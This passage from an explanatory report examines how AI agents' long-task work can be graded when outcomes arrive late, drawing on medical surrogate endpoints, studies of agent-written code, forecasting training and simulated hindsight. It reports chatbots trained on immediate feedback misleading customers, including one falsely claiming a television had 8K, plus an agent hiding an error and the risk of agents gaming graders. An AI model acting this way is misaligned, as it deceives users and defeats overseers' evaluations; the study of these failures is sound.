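Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing time to produce its own paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference, instead of checking it against a fixed list of correct results. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

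The agents did well on much of what a test script could have checked. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their reported results. A script could also have caught some of their faults, such as exceeding the nine-page limit. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed there, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

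AI reviewers had identified many of the same weaknesses. The agents could consult a separate model that read only the finished paper, and several outside reviewing tools. The separate model never recommended acceptance, but its verdict was mostly "weak reject", which was milder than the human reviewers' verdicts. It listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

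Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found many of the same failures.

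The experiment can't show how accurate the AI reviewers were. The human reviewers rejected both papers, so a judge that rejects everything would have agreed with them both times. To measure the AI reviewers' balanced accuracy, Kirgis and colleagues would also need agent-written papers that the human reviewers would accept, and neither agent produced one.

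## Outcomes that arrive after the episode ends

A grade given when an episode ends can only forecast later outcomes, because they haven't happened yet. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR could say whether they would merge a change that day, but not whether it would cause trouble six months later. A judge with the complete trajectory, access to the machine and unlimited time to review the work couldn't know that either.

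Some late failures have causes that a careful grader could already find, such as the shortened notes in the database migration. Other outcomes depend on events that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent chooses a supplier after checking prices, accounts and delivery records, and 90% of suppliers with records that good deliver on time. A judge that reads everything correctly should approve the choice, and it will be wrong one time in ten. If *q* is the probability of success given everything visible when the episode ends, the best possible verdict is right with probability

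$$\max(q,\,1-q)$$

The judge looks even worse when measured by balanced accuracy. If every choice in a batch looks equally sound, the judge passes them all and scores 50% without misreading any records.

A grade can still be useful if it predicts the later result well enough. Let *Z* be the policy that did the work, *S* whatever is visible at the end of the episode, including the grade, and *Y* the later result. Medical researchers have long asked when *S* can replace *Y*, because measuring *Y* can require waiting for patients to die.

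### When an early result can replace a late one

Researchers often accepted an early measurement as a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. By his definition, a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. He turned this into a condition that researchers could try to check, which in the notation above is

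$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The later result *Y* must not depend on the treatment once *S* is known. *S* must also carry some information about *Y*, and the treatment's effects on *S* must not cancel out in their effect on *Y*.

One of Prentice's examples is breast cancer screening, where *Z* is the screening programme, *Y* is death from breast cancer, and *S* is a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The death rate has to be the same with and without screening, both among women without that diagnosis and among women with it. The first requirement means "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that could kill. The second means it must be narrow enough that earlier screening makes no further difference to survival. Broadening the definition therefore makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

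For agents, *S* might be whether a code change passes its tests and *Y* whether it still works six months later. If 5% of one model's passing changes later break and 15% of another's do, the tests are not a valid surrogate for comparing the two models. This is true even if, for each model, changes that pass last much longer than changes that fail.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group had markedly better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Prentice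 thought the benefit might take a long time to appear and might never make up for the earlier damage.

His condition is also hard to check. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that it matches his definition only when the outcomes are binary, such as alive or dead. Statisticians have since developed a less demanding approach, which measures how closely treatment effects on the surrogate track those on the true outcome. Applying it to agents would require recorded late results from many past policies.

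### A hidden maintenance cost

Suppose a company has two coding agents. *S* is the share of requested features that work when the episode ends. *D* is the maintenance cost the code will cause over the next year, on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody can see yet. The value of the work to the company is

$$Y = 10S - 4D$$

| Policy | Working features (*S*) | Hidden cost (*D*) | Later value (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
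| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A grader that measures *S* perfectly gives B the higher score, but A is worth more. B's extra features add 2 points of value, but its extra maintenance takes away 3.2. B would be the better choice only if its hidden cost were below 0.7.

Prentice's condition fails here because the policy affects *Y* through *D*, which bypasses *S*. An agent with B's share of working features and A's hidden cost would produce a value of 7.2, so two agents with the same *S* can differ in value by 3.2 points. Measuring *S* more carefully wouldn't remove that difference.

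### The heart-drug trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate in medicine led to deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. It seemed reasonable that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would also prevent sudden deaths.

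The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9).

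*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but the deaths occurred because the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992, also with more deaths in the treated group. Extra beats might still have been a good warning sign in untreated patients, but stopping them with a drug did not put a patient in the same position as someone who had never had them.

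The agent that suppressed a web server's error message also hid a problem and caused a worse one later.

Doctors may also have applied the trial's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the results to many other heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only patients with a recent heart attack and frequent extra beats. Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from particular treatments and patients.

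### Predicting the late result from several early ones

A single early measurement may miss too much, but several together may capture most of what matters. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to combine them in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Their method needs older data that contain both early and late outcomes, and a new experiment that contains only early ones. From the older data, the researcher estimates the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes *S* and background characteristics *X*:

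$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups. If the experiment was randomised, the estimated effect on the late outcome is

$$E[\mu(S,X) \mid Z = 1] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid Z = 0]$$

According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method relies on three assumptions. First, no unobserved factor in the experiment may influence both who gets the treatment and how they do. Randomisation ensures this. Second, Prentice's condition must hold given both *S* and *X*. The third assumption, called comparability, is that people with the same *S* and *X* have the same distribution of late outcomes in the older data as in the new experiment.

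More early measurements make it more likely that the treatment's whole effect passes through them, but something unobserved may still influence both the early and the late outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes. For example, changes to a well-kept software project might pass the tests more often and also cause less trouble later. The older data would then exaggerate how much passing the tests matters, because an agent that learns to pass more tests doesn't make the project any better kept. In the worst case, a treatment improves the early outcome and harms the late one, as when a change to an online service increases short-term use but later drives people away.

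Surrogates sometimes work. Athey and her colleagues tested their surrogate index on a job-training experiment in California. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, it could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate from the full nine years of data. Early employment is itself part of the nine-year average, which probably helped.

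*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a surrogate index on discounts for a newspaper's digital subscribers. The researchers learned from past subscribers how early data related to later revenue, used this to predict revenue over 18 months, then waited to see what subscribers actually paid. After the first month, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those estimated from actual revenue. But a rule that chose discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice. Early revenue by itself was probably a poor guide because a discount lowers revenue immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays.

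Companies often use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects from short experiments, describes this method, the "autosurrogate". The company takes the short-run effect on a metric as its estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. An evaluator who uses a test result as it stands does the same with a factor of one, assuming that software that works tonight will work in six months.

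### Old data and a new policy

The job-training and newspaper results depended on past people being a good guide to present ones. A newly trained policy can violate this comparability assumption even when the older data look perfect.

Suppose the company with policies A and B has records of many earlier agents, and the ones that got more features working also wrote tidier code, so that their hidden cost was always *D* = 0.5 − 0.5*S*. Substituting this into the formula for *Y* gives

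$$Y = 10S - 4(0.5 - 0.5S) = 12S - 2$$

An analyst who didn't know about *D* would find that this line fits every earlier agent exactly. It correctly predicts 5.2 for A, but it predicts 7.6 for B, whose actual value is 4.0. The analyst couldn't have foreseen this error from the old data, because *S* and *Y* were perfectly correlated there. B differs from the earlier agents in how it gets features to work, perhaps by adding a special case for each one instead of changing the underlying design.

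If the company could measure *D* at the end of the episode, it could add it to the index and rank both policies correctly. In practice it would need an early sign of the later maintenance cost, and standard code-quality scores are a poor one, judging by *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*

### Commits, releases and users

Programming provides some of the best data on this problem, because version-control systems record what happens to code after someone accepts it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. They measured outcomes ranging from lines of code and commits (saved sets of changes) to releases (published versions of a program).

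The effects were smaller at stages closer to release. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases to steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

These figures can also show what happens when a surrogate fitted on an old tool is applied to newer ones. Autocomplete raised commits by 35.9% and releases by 10.2%, or about 0.28% more releases for each 1% increase in commits. The table applies that ratio to three interactive agents.

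| Tool | Rise in commits | Rise in releases predicted from autocomplete | Measured rise in releases (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 199.2% | 56.6% | 29.2% (6.0) |
| OpenAI Codex | 94.3% | 26.8% | 0.2% (4.3) |
| GitHub's interactive agent | 42.7% | 12.1% | 1.3% (8.2) |

The prediction, which uses commits to forecast releases, is too high for all three newer tools. The autocomplete ratio is imprecise, so chance could explain the gaps for Claude Code and GitHub's agent, but it is less likely to explain the gap for Codex. The tools also attract different developers.

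Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the resulting software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier groups had, on the iPhone or in the Android and Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

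This is evidence that increasing output doesn't automatically increase the benefit it is meant to produce. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of any particular piece of code. An app may go unused because it is bad or because nobody has found it yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Three months may also be too short for users to discover an app, and the number of ratings or downloads is only a proxy for its value to them.

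### A company that doubled its merged code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company over 28 months, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. Ten months later, they had nearly reached that target.

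The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 or 14 days after merging a change written by AI, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They call reverts and quick fixes short-horizon proxies, which miss defects, outages and how easy the code is to maintain. In the migration example, the customer complained after six weeks, so the data loss would not have appeared in a 14-day window.

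The same number of faults may also have led to fewer reverts, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone undoes the change that caused it, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

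The study also shows how little time there is to learn from late outcomes. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A company that waited six months to see how Sonnet 4.5's code held up would have had two newer models by then.

### Following merged code for months

Several research teams have followed agent-written code in open-source projects for longer, and they disagree about whether it lasts as long as human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows this disagreement in a comparison that includes studies by Popescu, Kraishan and Takerngsaksiri.

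| Study | Follow-up | What counts as the later result | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | Added lines still unchanged | Changed sooner |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | A confirmed fix to the same file | Odds of needing a fix 62% higher |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Further changes to the most-changed file | Fewer or about as many, depending on the agent |
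| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | A line changed or removed | Later for supervised agents, no clear difference for Devin |

The length of the follow-up can change the result within a single dataset. In an earlier analysis of the code that Rahman and colleagues used, lines written by agents and lines written by humans in the same projects changed at almost the same rate during the first 14 days. Over the whole period, the rate was 17% lower for the agents' lines.

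Developers also change code to add features, though, so a changed line is not necessarily a failure. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed files for six months and found that developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones, and that the changes were usually small. The files may have been sound, but the paper can't rule out that hardly anyone used them or that developers found them hard to understand.

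The reasons for code changes are more informative than their overall rate. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written lines overall, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, was 46% higher for agent code.

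This comes close to a test of Prentice's condition, with merging as *S*, the author (agent or human) as *Z*, and a later correction as *Y*. All the code had been merged, yet later corrections still depended on who wrote it. If the 46% is right and reflects the quality of the code, a merge is not a valid surrogate for comparing agents with people on later corrections. However, developers may give agents different jobs from the ones they do themselves, and the result would be the same if those jobs need more fixes whoever does them.

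Projects may also differ in how well a merge predicts whether code will need correcting later. Xia and Miller found that the extra maintenance burden of agent code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if review keeps out some of the code that later needs correcting. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so a merge there may predict less than it used to.

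The grader of the later result can also be wrong. To find out why developers had changed a line, Xia and Miller sorted commits with keyword rules and used a language model for unclear cases. Their classifier agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 commits (κ = 0.94). But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the classifier. Compared with human labels on 618 items, their keyword rules reached a κ of only 0.38, while three language models reached 0.69 to 0.72. In the earlier analysis of this code, one possible rule searched for "auth" anywhere in a commit message. It also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits, which made preventive maintenance seem far more common for agent code than for human code.

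Rahman and colleagues then ran 88 analyses of how long the code survived. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code more often than expected by chance. The results for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did, no more than after they shuffled the labels at random. None of the analyses within projects found a difference.

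All these studies start with merged code, so they can reveal false accepts but not false rejects. Nobody can observe how a rejected change would have fared. Their *S* is also coarse, since a merged change counts the same whether a reviewer admired it or nobody read it. A company could do better by recording which model wrote each change, its test results, the reviewer's verdict and any later fixes. It could then compare fix rates between models for changes with the same grade. If 5% of one model's changes later needed a fix and another model's true rate was 46% higher, or 7.3%, the company would need about 1,700 same-grade changes from each model to detect the difference reliably.

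## Waiting for the outcome or simulating it

A company that doesn't trust its early grades can wait for the real outcomes, but it will have fewer grades and get them later. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how wrong the early grades are, and in what way.

Suppose the company estimates a policy's success rate by averaging *n* grades. If each grade has variance σ², and the grades are too high or too low by *b* on average, the mean squared error of the estimate is

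$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Collecting more grades reduces only the second term. Near a success rate of 50%, σ² is 0.25. If a test script overstates success by five percentage points, *b*² is 0.0025 no matter how many episodes it grades. Real outcomes don't have this bias, so 100 of them give an estimate as accurate as the script's could ever be (0.25/100 = 0.0025). If the script were off by only one point, the company would need 2,500 outcomes to match it.

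When the company compares two policies, the script's bias distorts the result only if it differs between them, because a bias common to both cancels out. Prentice's criterion rules out such a difference. If the script favours one policy by three points, about 560 real outcomes per policy would give a comparison as accurate as the script's.

### How long a comparison takes

To detect a difference δ between two success rates near *p*, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the company needs roughly this many episodes per policy:

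$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a two-percentage-point difference near 50% requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 10,000 episodes per policy. If the company can run 100 long episodes a day, the 20,000 episodes for two policies take 200 days. If each outcome takes 90 days to appear, the last one arrives on day 290.

Epoch AI reported in 2026 that models stay at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. The comparison would take about six times as long, so by the time it finished, the company would probably no longer want to use either model.

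| Difference to detect | Episodes per day | Days to run them | Days until the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 200 | 290 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 110 |
| 5 points | 100 | 32 | 122 |
| 10 points | 100 | 8 | 98 |

The delay accounts for only 90 of the 290 days. A test script with equally noisy grades would still need 20,000 episodes, or 200 days, to detect the same difference. An early grade saves much more time if it is also less noisy than the outcome.

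Giving both policies the same tasks would also reduce the number of episodes needed. If their outcomes on a task had a correlation of 0.5, half as many episodes would be enough, and the comparison would take 190 days. But much real work is done only once, such as moving a company's customer database, so the two policies can't both be given the same task.

### Tracing a late result to one action

Even when the outcome arrives, it doesn't show which action caused it. Suppose one kind of action lowers the chance of success by ten points, and the agent takes it in 1% of episodes. The company would need about 200 episodes with that action to detect the effect, or about 20,000 episodes in total. It would also have to know which action to look at. If it tested 3,000 harmless actions at the 5% significance level, about 150 would seem to matter by chance.

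Reinforcement learning often handles this problem by averaging over many attempts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast news events and used one final reward to adjust every token of its reasoning. A careless step in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as a good one. Careless steps should lead to worse results on average, but learning this takes many outcomes. Approving each step as it happens would avoid the delay, but it would again rely on someone's prediction.

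### Forecasts as a source of real outcomes

Forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers have trained models on real later outcomes. The model gives a probability *p* that an event will happen, and the outcome *z* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *z*)², where lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

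$$E[(p-z)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the model's error and the second is luck. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and an overconfident forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25. When the event happens, though, the overconfident forecast always gets the better score. Showing reliably that 70% was the better forecast would take about 165 such events.

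Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by training on events that had already happened. They gave Qwen3-32B only news articles from before each forecast date, and used events that had occurred after the model's original training data ended. A separate model determined each outcome from later news. For each of 5,120 training questions, Qwen made four forecasts, and they compared each forecast's reward with the average of the four. This removes some of the luck, because all four forecasts are scored against the same outcome.

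After training, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 22 percentage points to 10. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large but did not have this training, scored 0.211. An earlier paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), used about 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. Its best system combined seven runs and scored 0.190 on a different set of questions.

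Past events can serve as training data for forecasting because a forecast doesn't normally change the event. Any forecast of an election can be scored against the result, including one by a model that didn't exist at the time. The result of last year's database migration reveals much less about a new agent, which might have written a different conversion script. To learn how well that script would have worked, someone has to run it and wait.

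Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited only a day for the outcomes in *FutureWorld*. At 20:00 each day, their system gave an agent 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. The agent searched the web and made its forecasts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the model.

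Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, then tested each day's versions on the same 500 questions. Forecasts generally became more accurate and better calibrated. The models could also look up prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so some of the improvement may come from learning to consult other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues don't determine whether it does.

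Even with a one-day delay, the system couldn't retrieve 35.65% of the outcomes on time, either because a website hadn't published them or because the event had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded those questions, which wastes work and may bias the training towards events that end on schedule. They describe longer delays as an unsolved problem. With daily updates and a 90-day delay, each reward would apply to something the model did about 90 updates earlier.

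Training on outcomes can also change how an agent gathers evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do its own searches before forecasting. Searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25, while accuracy rose and calibration error fell by 31%.

### Faster rewards for forecasters

A forecaster's developer can also use a prediction market's current price as the reward. If a share that pays 100 cents when the event happens costs 65 cents, the market's implied probability is 65%. When it doesn't use actual outcomes, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats these prices as the best available approximation of the true probability. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu (2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias.

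If the true probability is 70% and the market price implies 65%, the squared error is 0.0025. Averaging outcomes would take 84 events of the same kind to reach the same mean squared error. The price is therefore a better guide than a handful of outcomes, but a model trained to match it would also learn its five-point error.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) graded forecasting agents with a rubric instead of the outcome. They had examined 150 forecasting attempts on 30 live questions and found that attempts with errors in the research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They concluded that outcomes can't reveal such errors. But 30 questions may have been too few to show a difference, or some of the errors may not have affected the forecast.

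Their agent divides its research into segments and writes a summary after each one. A judge that doesn't know the outcome grades every segment on its searches, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth 0 to 2 points, and the reward is the average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Fabricated facts and a few other serious errors set the reward to −1 instead.

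Chai and colleagues prove that such local rewards can make training less noisy without changing its average direction. Suppose that after a segment, the forecaster has a 70% chance of a final reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0. Rewarding the segment with the final result adds noise from everything that happens later, whereas a reward of 0.7 has the same average without that noise. The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning that its score equals the expected final reward at every point. An average of 15 quality marks need not equal that expected reward, and checking whether it does would require real outcomes.

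On 126 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better), compared with 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the market's own prices. But the summaries and fine-tuning on example runs had already lowered the score to 0.162 before training on the rubric. On another benchmark, ForecastBench, most of the gain came with training on the rubric, which lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151. All the reinforcement learning used the rubric, so this comparison doesn't show whether real outcomes would have worked better or worse.

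### Asking users again later

Most agent work has no public outcome that a program can look up, but the user may know how it turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking users to rate an AI answer twice, immediately and again after they have had a chance to act on it.

They built a browser extension called BITE to do this. When a conversation is about one of nine topics, such as shopping or travel, the extension asks the user for a first rating. It then watches the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it shows the user the original conversation and asks for a new rating. Users can also choose to share their browsing history from the time in between.

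Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downwards, and relevance ratings changed 54 times, 36 of them downwards. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

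The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (*p* = 0.045), and it is weak evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and five independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 23% of the time. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, yet the *p*-value for clarity was 0.068. If those 29 ratings were independent, the *p*-value would be far lower, so the tests probably compared averages per person, with eight people at most. The study also had no group that gave a second rating without a related email, so some ratings might have fallen anyway.

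Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested whether BITE can collect delayed ratings. They didn't train a model, so the study doesn't show whether those ratings would improve one. An email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and a later opinion isn't an objective outcome. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, and two weeks is too short to see the consequences of a career decision.

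The delay might be a bigger obstacle than the number of ratings. BITE collected 71 paired ratings from eight people in 14 days. At that rate, 1,000 users would supply 20,000 in about a month. That would be enough to detect a two-point difference in the share of satisfied users, but only after about two days of experience with each answer.

### Simulated hindsight

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the outcome before grading the work. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of hindsight grading on chatbots that advise customers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer when they read them. Liang and colleagues argue that this encourages a chatbot to make customers too optimistic, because customers rate the advice before finding out whether it was good.

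In the main experiment, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features, but has to ask the chatbot about them because it has the full list. The customer then buys one or nothing. Two other settings used restaurants and online courses.

Liang and colleagues calculated the customer's true utility from the list. Buying nothing gives 0, and buying a product without the required feature gives −1. Buying a suitable product gives the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs $800 gets 0.8.

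A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and selected the preferred conversation from each pair. For immediate feedback, it compared the conversations alone, while for "partial hindsight" it was first told whether the product the customer had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons per setting, with either PPO, which rewards new answers using a learned model of the preferences, or DPO, which learns directly from the recorded comparisons. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

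| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. A company that chose between these chatbots by satisfaction would pick the one that was worst for its customers.

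In one example, a list showed two televisions with 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third at $1,010 with no resolution given. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest one also had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who made hypothetical purchases in ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

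| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so they would not have shown which chatbot gave better advice. The differences in the second rating, utility and regret were all highly significant. But the median participant finished in under five minutes and had no money at stake, and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance. The experiment shows how people react to learning a hidden fact, but does not show how they feel after owning a television for a year.

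Liang and colleagues also checked whether the simulated customers had the same preferences as people. In all ten scenarios tested, the model made the same choice as the majority of 30 participants. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten in about 6% of such tests.

### What the simulator has to get right

A simulator doesn't have to be perfect to rank policies correctly. Let *s* be a policy's true success rate, *u* the share of its failures that the simulator turns into successes, and *v* the share of its successes that the simulator turns into failures. The simulated success rate is

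$$\hat{s} = s(1-v) + (1-s)u = u + s(1-u-v)$$

Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 50%. If *u* and *v* are both 10% for both policies, the simulated rates are 58% and 50%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but A still comes first. If the simulator misses 30% of B's failures instead of 10%, B's simulated rate rises to 60%, above A's 58%.

To avoid such errors, Liang and colleagues have the simulator predict what happens after a purchase without using the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by praising the product. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training, the predictions were less accurate, but true utility under PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator.

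This independence is harder to achieve when the agent writes software. The simulator can ignore the agent's closing summary, but it has to read the code to predict whether the code will fail. An agent could then learn to write code that looks reliable to the simulator.

The simulation must also include the consequences that matter. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The simulated outcome would have shown that the racks were adjustable, but not that the customer had paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals the full information.

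Stopping the simulation too early causes a similar error. Liang and colleagues prove that if each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, ignoring everything after *N* steps can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If a step is one day and γ is 0.99, the bound after 30 days is still 73% of its largest possible value. After 90 days it is 40%, and after a year 2.5%. These are worst cases, and they assume that the simulator is right about every day it covers.

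For the television, the simulator had little to predict, since the answer was already on a list that the customer couldn't see. The database migration would be much harder, because a simulator would have to work out that the new database cuts long notes short and that someone will eventually need the missing text. A model that could do this might have found the fault by reading the conversion script. Simulation could still help by prompting the model to consider what an employee would do with the notes, but none of these studies tested that on long agent tasks.

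## Training and selecting on long-task grades

A developer who trains on grades, or keeps whichever version of an agent scores best, tends to favour work that the grader overrates. This happens even if the grader is right on average, because a high grade can come from good work or from a grading error in the agent's favour.

### The best score out of many

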